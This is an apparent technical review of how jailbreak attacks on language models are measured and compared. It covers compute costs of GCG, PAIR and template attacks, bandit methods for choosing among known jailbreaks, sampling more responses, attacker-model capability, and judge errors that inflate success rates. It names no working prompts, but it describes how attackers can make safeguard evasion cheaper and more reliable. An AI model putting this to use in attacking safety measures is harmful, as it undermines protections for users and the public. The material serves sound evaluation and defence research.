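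An overall figure can hide categories in which a model is more vulnerable. Under templates, the compute to 50% risk on the SafeRL model was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime, with about a fivefold difference between them. On JailbreakBench, the difference between the highest and lowest categories was about threefold. Requests in different categories are not equally difficult, so the low figure for cybercrime does not prove that the training neglected it. However, an attacker interested in cybercrime needs less compute than the average suggests.

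All of these attacks also used little compute in absolute terms. A complete GCG run on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the model, or at most about three minutes per request. Template and PAIR runs took between half an hour and an hour, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose making attacks require too much compute to be worthwhile. This may be a reasonable defense, but none of these models came close to achieving it.

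### Saturating curves

Instead of choosing a threshold such as 50%, an evaluator can fit a formula to the whole curve. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) did this for four kinds of attack: optimisation, repeated refinement of a prompt, selection among random samples, and genetic algorithms. They measured all the attacks in FLOPs and fitted a saturating exponential to the attackers' success scores. The usual form of such a curve is

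success at compute C = A × (1 − e^(−C/c))

where A is the ceiling and c sets how fast the curve approaches it. With a ceiling of 80% and c equal to 50 TFLOPs, success would be 51% at 50 TFLOPs, 69% at 100 and 79% at 200. Two attacks can then differ in their ceiling, their speed or both, and an evaluator no longer has to record an attack that stalls at 49% as infinitely expensive.

Attacks that rewrote prompts tended to use compute more efficiently than those based on optimisation. To find out why, the researchers compared single updates from the same starting point, and the rewriting attacks made more progress per update. The rewritten prompts were also harder to detect. Attacks typically succeeded more easily with requests for misinformation than with other requests.

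The efficiency result agrees with the Tulu and Qwen tests, where PAIR always needed less compute than GCG to reach a 50% success rate when both reached it. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite. On ten models, GCG succeeded on an average of 28% of requests and PAIR on 13%. A third attack, which makes random changes to a string inside a ready-made template, reached 89% and also needed the least compute. The researchers gave every model a protective system message and ran PAIR for only three rounds, though with 20 parallel conversations, and either choice could have lowered PAIR's success rate. The ranking of attack families by compute therefore depends on the set-up, as does their ranking by attempts.

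The fitted ceiling can also be misleading, because a slowly rising curve can look as if it has stopped. Suppose an attack follows the power law from the earlier worked example, with 60% success after 100 attempts and α = 0.4. Its success rate would be 30% after 25 attempts and 47% after 50. A saturating exponential with a ceiling of 65% matches all three values to within one percentage point. After 1,000 attempts, however, the power law gives 84% and the saturating curve gives 65%. If every attempt uses the same compute, plotting success against FLOPs instead of attempts does not solve this problem.

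The fit within the tested range cannot show which forecast is right. Halder and colleagues found both power-law and exponential approaches to full success, depending on the attack, so one formula is unlikely to suit every case. Howe and colleagues used yet another curve for their classifiers, in which the odds of success grow as a power of the compute:

success / (1 − success) = B × C^a

Here B and a are constants estimated for each model and attack. At low compute, the success rate grows as a power law, and at high compute the failure rate falls as a power law, so there is no ceiling below 100%. A reported ceiling is informative if the evaluator ran the attack well past the point where the curve flattened, and is mostly an assumption otherwise.

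An attack's success rate can plateau when the attack is optimised against a model other than its target. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, then sent the strings to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed system. Success rose quickly and levelled off at 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. They infer that the quality of the strings and the resistance of the new target limited success, rather than a lack of compute. This fits the data for the ten steps they tested, but a longer run or a better model to optimise against might have moved the plateau.

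### Prompts found once and reused

The transfer experiment also shows that the cost of finding a prompt can be separate from the cost of using it. If finding a prompt costs D, using it costs r, and it serves for m requests, the average cost per request is

D / m + r

A prompt that took 10,000 TFLOPs to find and 9 TFLOPs per request to use would require an average of 59 TFLOPs per request over 200 requests, but only 9.1 over 100,000. Someone who downloads the prompt from a website needs only the 9 TFLOPs per request.

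Attack comparisons often count the compute used to discover one attack but only the compute used to reuse another. Ehghaghi and colleagues count every candidate string that GCG tries for every request. For templates, they count only generating the response and judging it, because other researchers had already designed the templates. The 6.4-fold difference on the base model is accurate for an attacker who already has the templates. It does not show that inventing a good template is easier than running GCG, and the human work of inventing one has no natural equivalent in FLOPs.

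Boreiko and colleagues concede in their appendix that their measure would count looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a table as an attack using zero FLOPs. They add that two of the attacks they tested start from ready-made prompts or strings, so the measure omits part of the effort behind them. One of these two attacks ranked first in their comparison.

They answer that developers will probably fix known templates in newer models, so such attacks do not last. The evidence for this is mixed. The CodeAttack templates did much worse on recent commercial models than on older ones in the comparison at equal attempts. But the eight disguises in the study by Ehghaghi and colleagues come from a 2023 paper and still succeeded within ten steps on 83% to 99% of HarmBench requests across the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. FAR.AI also reports in *Security Stress Test* that a known weakness remained entirely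 unfixed in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Developers have reason to measure both the effort needed to find a jailbreak and the effort needed to reuse it. The first affects how long a model stays secure after they fix the last known jailbreak, and the second affects how many people can exploit the next one. AISI measured a 40-fold difference between two systems in the expert effort needed to find a jailbreak.

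Boreiko and colleagues also disagree with Ehghaghi and colleagues about whether extra compute is a real obstacle. They tested two filters on Llama 2 7B that block unnatural-looking text. One uses simple statistics of word fragments, and the other uses the language model's own estimate of how likely the text is. When they adapted their best attack to each filter, it succeeded on 62% of 50 requests against each, but the second filter raised the median compute about 4.5-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues would count that as an improvement, since attackers need more compute. Boreiko and colleagues say it gives a false sense of robustness, because a test with a fixed budget would miss jailbreaks that still exist.

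Both views can be right, depending on how long attacks continue to need the extra compute. The defender benefits as long as every attack on the second filter has to run the large model many times. That benefit disappears, without any change to the model, if someone finds a substitute for those runs that needs less compute or shares the finished prompts.

### Closed models and the price of compute

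He and colleagues chose target calls partly because outsiders can only estimate the FLOPs of a closed model. They also argue that attacks with equal FLOPs can need very different amounts of access to the target. One GCG step on the Tulu base model, for example, uses as much compute as six template attempts, but a provider watching for abuse would see one suspicious prompt from the GCG step and six from the template attempts.

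Ehghaghi and colleagues defend using FLOPs because they can be converted to energy, processor time or money by multiplying by a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract. A ranking by FLOPs should therefore carry over to each of these. Running time, by contrast, can vary by orders of magnitude for the same attack, depending on the processor and the software.

A ranking of attacks by FLOPs carries over to money only if the same conversion factor applies to every part of the attack. Suppose one attack uses 10 TFLOPs on the target and 60 on a helper model, and another uses 40 on the target and no helper. The second uses fewer TFLOPs, 40 rather than 70. But if the provider charges five times as much per operation as the attacker pays to run the helper at home, the first attack is cheaper, at 110 units to the second's 200, where a unit is the price of one TFLOP at home. An evaluator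 who pays for access to a closed model can take the cost from the bill instead of converting, but that cost reflects the provider's prices at the time.

Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOPs may not capture practical limits such as memory speed, latency and parallelism. They have not yet applied the method to closed frontier models. The FLOP total also does not account for differences in capability between helpers of the same size. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* studied more than 500 pairs of helper and target, and found that more capable helpers were better attackers and that success dropped sharply once the target became more capable than the helper. Two helpers with seven billion parameters use the same compute per token, but the better one may need far fewer attempts, so switching to it can lower the measured compute needed to break an unchanged target.

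## Experiments on choosing the next prompt

Two evaluators can test the same model with the same collection of prompts and the same number of attempts, and still report very different success rates, because one of them knows which prompts to try. Suppose the collection has 20 prompts. On any request, one prompt succeeds half the time and each of the others 1% of the time. An evaluator who tries five different prompts at random has a one-in-four chance of including the good one, so the expected success rate is

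1/4 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.99⁴) + 3/4 × (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 17%

An evaluator who knows the good prompt and sends it five times gets 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Both figures are an ASR@5 for the same model.

The 97% figure holds only if repeats are independent. If the good prompt always works on half of the requests and never on the other half, five repeats succeed on only 50%. Sending it once and then trying four others succeeds on 52% whether or not repeats are independent, which is three times the rate for random choice.

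### Who paid to learn which prompt was best

One way to find the good prompt before the test is to send each of the 20 prompts ten times on practice requests. Those 200 attempts identify the good prompt about 99% of the time. If the test list has 100 requests, they add two attempts per request, slightly more than the attack itself uses, which is 1.9 on average if the evaluator stops at the first success.

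A fair comparison gives the random search the same total number of attempts. With seven attempts per request instead of five, it succeeds on 23% of requests, still far below selection. If the test list has only ten requests, the learning adds 20 attempts per request. A random search with 25 attempts could try every prompt once and repeat five of them, and it would succeed on 66% of requests. The advantage of selection falls from 80 points to 31.

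Whether to count the learning as part of the search effort depends on the attacker, as it does for the compute used to find a reusable prompt. The 97% figure is the right measure of the risk from someone who downloads a ranking of known jailbreaks. But an evaluator who compares two search methods has to count the learning for both, or the method with more practice will look better.

### Fixed orders, priors and online feedback

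The simplest way to choose prompts is to use the same fixed order for every request. The order can be random or based on how often each prompt worked in earlier tests. Those earlier success rates serve as a prior, which is a starting estimate of each prompt's chance of working. An evaluator can also update the estimates as results come in during the test, which is called online feedback.

Online feedback creates what statisticians call the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a balance between exploring uncertain options and exploiting those that have paid well. A gambler who always picks the machine with the best record so far may never return to a good one that happened not to pay out on the first try.

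Thompson sampling is a common solution. The evaluator keeps a Beta distribution for each prompt, the same family that SABER uses for the difficulty of requests. To choose a prompt, the evaluator draws a random number from each distribution and picks the prompt with the highest number. A success adds one to that prompt's α, and a failure adds one to its β. A prompt with few trials has a wide distribution, so the evaluator sometimes draws a high number from it and tries the prompt again.

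Suppose a prompt worked on 60% of practice requests, and the evaluator counts that record as five attempts, with three successes and two failures. Adding one to each count, so that neither can start at zero, gives α = 4 and β = 3, for an average success rate of 57%. Ten failures in a row would raise β to 13 and lower the average to 24%.

With online feedback, the result on one request depends on the results of earlier ones. A longer list of requests gives the search method more opportunity to learn, so the success rate can be higher even if the requests are no easier.

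### Thirty attacks, five attempts

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares these ways of choosing on a fixed library of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues had reproduced. The researchers allowed five attempts on each of 100 JailbreakBench requests and stopped at the first success. An attempt is one run of an attack, which can include several calls to the target.

They estimated each attack's past success rate on 50 other requests. They then tested four policies: ordering the attacks by past success, having GPT-4o rank them for each request from descriptions of how they work, Thompson sampling, and GPT-4o's ranking combined with online feedback. These are the results for GPT-5.2, with success rates within five attempts:

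| Policy | With past rates | Average attempts, with past rates | Without past rates | With past rates, behind a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success only | 77% | 2.60 | 19% (random order) | 19% |
| GPT-4o ranking | 79% | 2.50 | 55% | 28% |
| Thompson sampling | 78% | 2.53 | 64% | 25% |
| GPT-4o ranking and feedback | 80% | 2.40 | 61% | 35% |

Using past success rates to choose a fixed order raised its score from 19% to 77%, with the same model, attacks and number of attempts. The 19% is not a reliable baseline, though, because the experiment probably used the same random order for every request, which makes the result depend on which attacks happened to come first. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the random order succeeded on 15% of requests at the first attempt and 72% within three. If each request had its own random order, every position would have the same expected success rate, and three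 attempts could reach only about 45%.

Given the past rates, the other guidance raised success on the undefended model by at most three points within five attempts. It helped more on the first attempt, where success rose from 36% to 44% with both kinds of guidance. Thompson sampling can lower success when the prior is already good, because it uses some attempts to explore. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it succeeded on 86% of requests at the first attempt, compared with 92% for the fixed order.

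The prior became much less useful when the researchers put GPT-5.2 behind Llama Guard, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs. The attack with the best past record dropped out of the top ten, and the attack previously ranked seventh became the best. The fixed order succeeded on 19% of requests, compared with 35% for the policy with both kinds of guidance. An evaluator who reused the old order would have overestimated the protection from the filter.

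The tables don't count the runs needed to measure the past rates. Trying 30 attacks on 50 requests takes 1,500 runs for each model, or 15 for every request in the test, compared with the average of 2.6 that the study reports. For an evaluator with no earlier results, the fairest measure is the 64% reached by Thompson sampling without past rates, since it did all its learning within the test. The 78% applies to an evaluator who already has the earlier results.

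The researchers report that the GPT-4o ranking used about 11,900 tokens per request. Combined with feedback, it reduced the tokens used on attacks from 3,535 to 2,446. About 90% of the ranking's input came from a cache, which providers usually charge less for, but the uncached remainder was at least 1,200 tokens, more than the 1,089 saved. Thompson sampling saved as many attack tokens without a ranking model.

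The order of the requests also affected Thompson sampling's success rate within five attempts, which varied by two to eight points across five orders, depending on the model and defence. Adding the GPT-4o ranking reduced the variation to two points or less.

### Larger collections of prompts

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of choosing among 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open models. The selector learned from one attempt on each of 9,036 requests, then made one attempt on each of 1,239 test requests. Thompson sampling beat random choice by 37 percentage points on average, and EXP3, a bandit method that assumes less about how results arise, beat random choice by 27.

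The test used one attempt per request, but the practice phase used more than seven attempts for every request in the test. Without the practice phase, when the selector had to learn during the test, the bandit methods succeeded significantly less often.

A selector can learn on a model other than the target. Shukla and colleagues trained EXP3 on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, then used it to attack the 27-billion version. It succeeded on 87% of requests, two percentage points less than when it had trained on the larger model itself. Warm-up calls to the target, which He and colleagues count, would not be needed here. Training did not always transfer so well. A selector trained on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 21% of requests against Grok, a commercial model.

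*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared a random selector with a bandit algorithm, giving each 10,000 attempts. The bandit started with no experience, so the attempts it learned from counted toward its 10,000. On Llama-3-70B, 8.8% of the random selector's attempts succeeded, compared with 45.0% of the bandit's.

However, the bandit chose the harmful requests as well as the tactics, so it could concentrate on requests that the model handled badly. It had about five times as many successes as the random selector (4,500 against 876), but they covered only 22% more requests (1,052 against 864). A bandit that explored more had a lower success rate, 15.5%, but covered 1,321 requests. A developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible would prefer that bandit.

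Red-Bandit also learns during the test, by choosing among ten styles of attack. On GPT-4o, one version succeeded on 30% of requests with one attempt and 93% within ten. Atoxia, an attack that does not adapt to its target in this way, succeeded on 48% with one attempt and 82% within ten. The judge checked only for refusal phrases, so both methods' rates may include many false successes.

### More responses instead of better prompts

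An attacker can also use less compute to choose a prompt and more to sample responses to it. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in FLOPs for five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the prompt from every step of each attack and collected many responses to it, so they could calculate afterwards how any division of compute between the two would have performed.

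Attacks that optimise a prompt usually sample one response at the end, although one optimisation step used 35 to 392 times as much compute as sampling an additional response, depending on the attack. By moving compute from optimisation to sampling, Beyer and colleagues matched the original success rates with up to 100 times less compute, or raised them by up to 37 percentage points with the same compute.

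For GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the saving in compute comes from running fewer optimisation steps and sampling more responses. The attack succeeded on 37% of requests with 250 steps and one response, and on 46% with five steps and 50 responses. By the study's figures for each step and response, the shorter attack used about 45 times less compute. Those figures leave out the judge, which has to read 50 responses instead of one. Including an eight-billion-parameter judge that reads 500 tokens per response would reduce the factor to about 37.

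The number of responses also changed which model looked safer. With one response after 250 steps, GCG succeeded on 20% of requests against Gemma 3 1B and 37% against Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses, it succeeded on 87% against Gemma and 79% against Llama. The second gap, eight requests out of 100, could be chance, but Gemma's earlier advantage had disappeared. Beyer and colleagues attribute the change to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severely harmful responses.

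They also checked whether the prompts improved during each attack by comparing later prompts with the first one, using the same number of responses for each. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts. For the other attacks, most of the apparent benefit of searching came from sampling more responses. Even GCG mainly made refusals rarer and did not make the compliant answers more harmful.

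This is consistent with the large gains from selection, because the prompts in a library can differ greatly in how well they work, whereas successive versions of one prompt may be almost equally effective. The study covers only open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and its schedules fixed the number of responses in advance. An attacker who decided during the search whether to optimise or sample might do better.

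### The capability of the attacker

When a helper model writes the prompts, their quality depends on the helper's ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of helper and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that none would refuse to help, then ran up to four attacks against 29 targets on 50 HarmBench requests. They allowed up to 25 attempts and kept the best attack for each pair.

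They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The capability gap is the difference between the two models' scores after a transformation called the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds:

gap = logit(helper's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

For the typical target, success then follows

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

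If the helper and target both score 62%, the predicted success rate is 31%. The predicted rate falls to 7% if only the target's score rises to 82%, and increases to 73% if only the helper's does. The same attack with the same number of attempts can therefore make a model look safe or unsafe depending on which helper writes the prompts.

Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that these models had unusually strict safety training, so capability alone does not determine robustness. MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect measure of attacking skill, and a weak model trained specially for jailbreaking could attack more successfully than predicted.

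Panfilov and colleagues also varied the judge that guides the attack. A more capable judge raised the success rate when they evaluated only the prompt it ranked highest, but the choice of judge made almost no difference when they evaluated all 25 prompts. Good selection helps most when the budget covers only a small part of the candidates.

The formula implies that an evaluator who keeps using the same helper will record falling success rates as new models become more capable. Some of that fall is real, because attackers with the same helper would also succeed less often. But attackers can switch to a better helper, and an evaluator who doesn't will overestimate how safe the new models are.

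### The case that weak search flatters models

Many security researchers worry more about low attack success rates than about rates raised by clever searching, because a low rate may only show that the evaluator searched badly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack works. On this view, stronger search corrects an error that made the defence look safer than it was.

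The main evidence comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker makes a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The usual attacks find the change by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the result. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, which stopped the usual attacks, but small changes could still fool the classifier. The researchers designed attacks that worked around this obstacle and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

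They also list signs that an attack is malfunctioning, such as random search succeeding where a gradient attack fails. Similarly, in the comparison at equal attempts, random variation far outperformed the tree search against gpt-oss-120b. The parallel is loose because the tree search does not use gradients, but the tree search's low success rate is probably due more to a poor match between the attack and the model than to the model's strength.

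Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard test that needs no adjustment. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from published papers. In all but one case, a version using slightly more computation found the model less robust than its developers had reported. For 13 models, the standard test put accuracy under attack more than ten points below the reported figure. They also found that the most popular attack stopped improving after a few iterations, so the number of iterations was a poor measure of its strength. Giving two attacks equal computation therefore does not make the comparison fair if one of them wastes most of it.

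Developers often missed weaknesses in their own defences even when they had tried to tailor attacks to them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen such defences and found that no single strategy would have worked on all of them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews this history and concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to scale.

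The pattern has recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested newer models, describes the large gap between adaptive and static attacks as its clearest result.

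Weak search can also exaggerate the benefit of a defence, even when the defended and undefended models face the same search. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares a text-retrieval model with a version trained to resist manipulation. The training seemed to reduce the attack's success much more when the search budget was small than when it was larger.

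These are strong reasons to distrust a low success rate from a weak search, but unlimited search is not the right basis for comparing models. Image researchers limit how far an attacker may change the picture. Athalye and colleagues note that without such a limit, any classifier should fail every time. Evaluators of language models have no agreed limit on how far a prompt may depart from the original request. If they also leave the number of attempts open, attack success rates for most models will approach 100%, and the differences between models will disappear. Limiting the number of attempts preserves those differences, but the evaluator has to use the strongest search available for each model within that limit.

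## Successes that are scoring errors or lucky draws

A longer search gives the judge more chances to score a failed attack as a success, and it finds more prompts that work once but rarely again. Counting these as ordinary successes overstates how often the model fails, how reliable the attack is, or both.

### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

Most automated attacks stop working on a request at the first response the judge accepts, whether or not the judge is right. Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly accepts a share f of its harmless responses, known as the false-positive rate. If the errors are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one in k:

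1 − (1 − f)^k

With f at 1%, this perfectly safe model scores 1% after one attempt, 10% after ten and 63% after 100. Nguyen and colleagues do the same calculation for 50 attempts and get 39.5%. They conclude that checking a judge on individual responses isn't enough if its verdicts also decide when a search has succeeded.

The damage is greatest on hard requests. The table assumes a judge that recognises every harmful response and wrongly accepts 1% of the harmless ones, with 100 attempts allowed:

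| True chance of success per attempt | Chance of a genuine success | Chance of a recorded success | Share of accepted responses that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| 1% | 63% | 87% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 0 | 0% | 63% | 100% |

Easy requests succeed early, so recorded successes that come late in a search are more likely to be false. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, where they had language models write programs until one passed a benchmark's basic tests, then ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of tests. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and gently for others. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remained, a program that passed was more likely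 to be wrong. The same explanation applies beyond software tests, wherever the judge makes mistakes and the tasks vary in difficulty.

The 63% depends on the errors being independent and equally likely on every request. But a judge tends to misclassify particular kinds of response, and a model tends to answer the same request in similar ways, so errors cluster on certain requests. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of responses on a tenth of the requests and none elsewhere, its average error rate is still 1%, but the safe model's score levels off at 10%. If it accepts every response on 1% of the requests and none elsewhere, the score stays at 1% however long the search runs. Stroebl and colleagues traced most of their effect to a subset of tasks with poor tests.

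Clustered errors produce fewer false successes, but they are harder to remove. If errors are independent, asking the judge for a second verdict on each accepted response would cut the error rate from 1% to 0.01%, and the safe model's score after 100 attempts from 63% to 1%. But a second verdict does not help if the judge misreads the same response the same way each time.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested this with four judges and a large set of human labels. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on the responses that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would have been about the same in both cases. A panel of such judges can therefore all agree on a wrong verdict.

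### The bias in a single attempt

A judge can distort a comparison even when each request gets only one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

where a is the true share of harmful responses, TPR is the true-positive rate (the share of harmful responses that the judge accepts as successes) and FPR is the false-positive rate.

They imagine two models that both comply half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The first model nevertheless scores 46% and the second 60%. Those figures imply the following error rates:

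| | TPR | FPR | True rate | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.76 | 0.16 | 50% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
| Second model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 50% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

The judge makes equally many mistakes on both models, but on the second, more of them are harmless responses counted as successes rather than successes it missed. If both models complied only 2% of the time, the measured success rates would be 17% for the first and 31% for the second, because nearly all the responses would be harmless and most of the counted successes would be false positives.

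Reversals of this kind occur in real comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges scored the same attack. A rule-based judge put its success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. According to the same study, both judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of responding safely for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models.

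The error rate also varies with the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, the judge that looks for refusal phrases scored 96.0% of cases as successes, while the language-model judge scored 2.7%. The attack ranked first of eight under the first judge and last under the second. On the open model Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, which is not a harmful answer.

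### How accurate the judges are

In June 2026, Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench. One was the benchmark's own classifier, trained for the task. The other three were small general-purpose models with a short instruction to decide whether the response complied. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are truly harmful, and recall is another name for the true-positive rate. The last column follows from the published figures:

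| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier missed about seven of the 270 harmful responses but wrongly labeled about 52 of the 326 harmless ones, or 16%, as harmful. The general models mostly made the opposite error, and two missed the great majority of harmful responses. An evaluator using Qwen2.5-3B would have reported that 3% of responses were harmful, while people judged 45% to be harmful. Gao didn't tune the instructions and tested no frontier model, so these recall figures are weak evidence of how a carefully prompted, more capable judge would perform.

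Missed successes lower the measured rate, but more attempts can partly make up for them. If a judge with a recall of 0.17 misses successes at random, the search needs about six times as many attempts to record one. More attempts don't help if the judge consistently misses a certain style of answer. Gao added a sentence of refusal to the start of harmful responses that the judges had correctly accepted, leaving the rest unchanged. The three general-model judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, and the classifier reversed 0.4%. Two of the general models' figures are based on only 16 and 47 responses. Still, under such a judge, a model that apologises before complying could look much safer than one that just complies.

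To correct for false positives, Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. On these 596 responses this turns the classifier's 53% into 44%, close to the true 45%. But precision depends on how common harmful responses are. With the same error rates and only 5% of responses harmful, the classifier would report 20% and its precision would be 24%. Multiplying by the old precision of 0.835 would give 17%, more than three times the true rate. Solving the bias formula for a avoids the problem:

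a = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This recovers the 5% if the judge's error rates are the same on the new responses. It corrects the rate for one attempt and can't be applied directly to ASR@k, where errors accumulate.

Some newer judges do better. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, using the same underlying language model for the five that needed one. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each. Its false-positive rate was 5.8% on the first set and 3.9% on the second, which contained no outright refusals. The judge from JailbreakBench had a precision of 64.7% on the second set, so about a third of the successes it recorded were false. JADES was developed by the same researchers who compiled the first set, but it ranked first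 on both sets.

Even a 3.9% false-positive rate, if it applied to every response, would give a perfectly safe model a measured attack success rate of 98% after 100 attempts. But most responses from a safe model are flat refusals, which a good judge rarely misreads. If 95% of responses are flat refusals and the judge makes errors at the 3.9% rate only on the other 5%, the measured success rate after 100 attempts is 18%.

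Schwinn and colleagues ran five attacks, including plain repetition of the request, on four open models and collected 6,642 human labels for responses that one judge had already accepted as successful. By the published counts, 5,205 of those labels, or 78%, marked the response as harmless. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its statement that the lowest harm scores were the most common agrees with the counts. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance. This result applies only to responses that have already passed one judge, so it doesn't contradict the much higher accuracy that Mu and Gao found on more ordinary mixtures.

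However, those are exactly the responses that a long search sends to the evaluator. In one comparison, random variation had the highest success rate of the attacks before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the evaluator's precision, and the lowest afterwards. Their correction multiplies a request's success by the probability that a single accepted response is genuine. This is too harsh when a request has several accepted responses, because only one has to be genuine. The change in ranking is a reason to read the responses, but it doesn't establish that random variation is the weakest attack.

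### Prompts that work once

Even a correctly scored success can be a poor guide to what will happen next time. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful response 10% of the time and the judge makes no mistakes. An evaluator who sends it up to 20 times has an 88% chance of recording a success, but someone who then sends it once more has only a 10% chance of getting a harmful response.

To test how reliably successful prompts work, Hughes and colleagues took the altered prompts that had succeeded in their searches and sent each one another 100 times. At a temperature of 1, the prompts produced harmful responses on average 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The text average ranged from 15% on Gemini Pro to 46% on Claude Sonnet. At a temperature of 0, prompts tended to work either nearly always or almost never.

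A search can find effective prompts even if the prompts it finds succeed only 30% of the time on average when retried. Suppose 5% of the prompts in a large collection work half the time and the rest work 2% of the time. A randomly chosen prompt succeeds on 4.4% of attempts. Of the prompts that succeed on a first try, 57% are the kind that work half the time, so on a second try the group succeeds 29% of the time on average. That is almost seven times the rate for a random prompt, but 43% of the group work only 2% of the time, and the evaluator can't identify them from a single success.

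In a Qualcomm study of May 2026, Monteuuis and colleagues examined how well published attacks hold up when repeated. Their example is a prompt that works in five of ten tries although the attack has a published success rate of 80%. Their main experiments covered four attacks on five open models. Success rates fell when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row, but the fall disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, even though the target's responses still varied with chance. The ten verdicts must therefore have concerned the same response, so the fall shows how often the judge's verdicts were inconsistent, not how often the prompts stopped working. Raising the judge's temperature to 1 lowered some success rates by as much as 54 points. The study is strong evidence that a single verdict from a randomly sampling judge is unreliable, but Hughes and colleagues' experiment is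 better evidence on whether a prompt works again.

Refusals of unaltered harmful requests are also unstable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four open models 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge labeled each response a refusal, a partial answer or compliance, and between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label. Inconsistent judging caused some of these changes, including at least 9 of 81 for one model at temperature zero. Labels varied most on requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear what the model should do.

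### When one harmful answer is enough

A security researcher could reply that repeatability matters only to the defender, because an attacker who gets a harmful answer once can save it. On this view, a prompt that works one time in ten is a serious weakness if the attacker can try it 20 times.

The reply is right for harms caused by the text itself. Nguyen and colleagues give harassment as an example, and defamatory articles and fake news stories are others. The attacker can read ten drafts and use the one that serves the purpose. The same applies to short pieces of malicious code, which the attacker can test by running them.

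The case for counting a lucky draw as a success is weaker where the attacker needs correct instructions and can't check them. A novice who gets one accurate answer about a dangerous chemical process among several wrong ones doesn't know which to follow. Human labels don't always show whether the instructions would work, since Schwinn and colleagues asked their labellers to count an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would fail.

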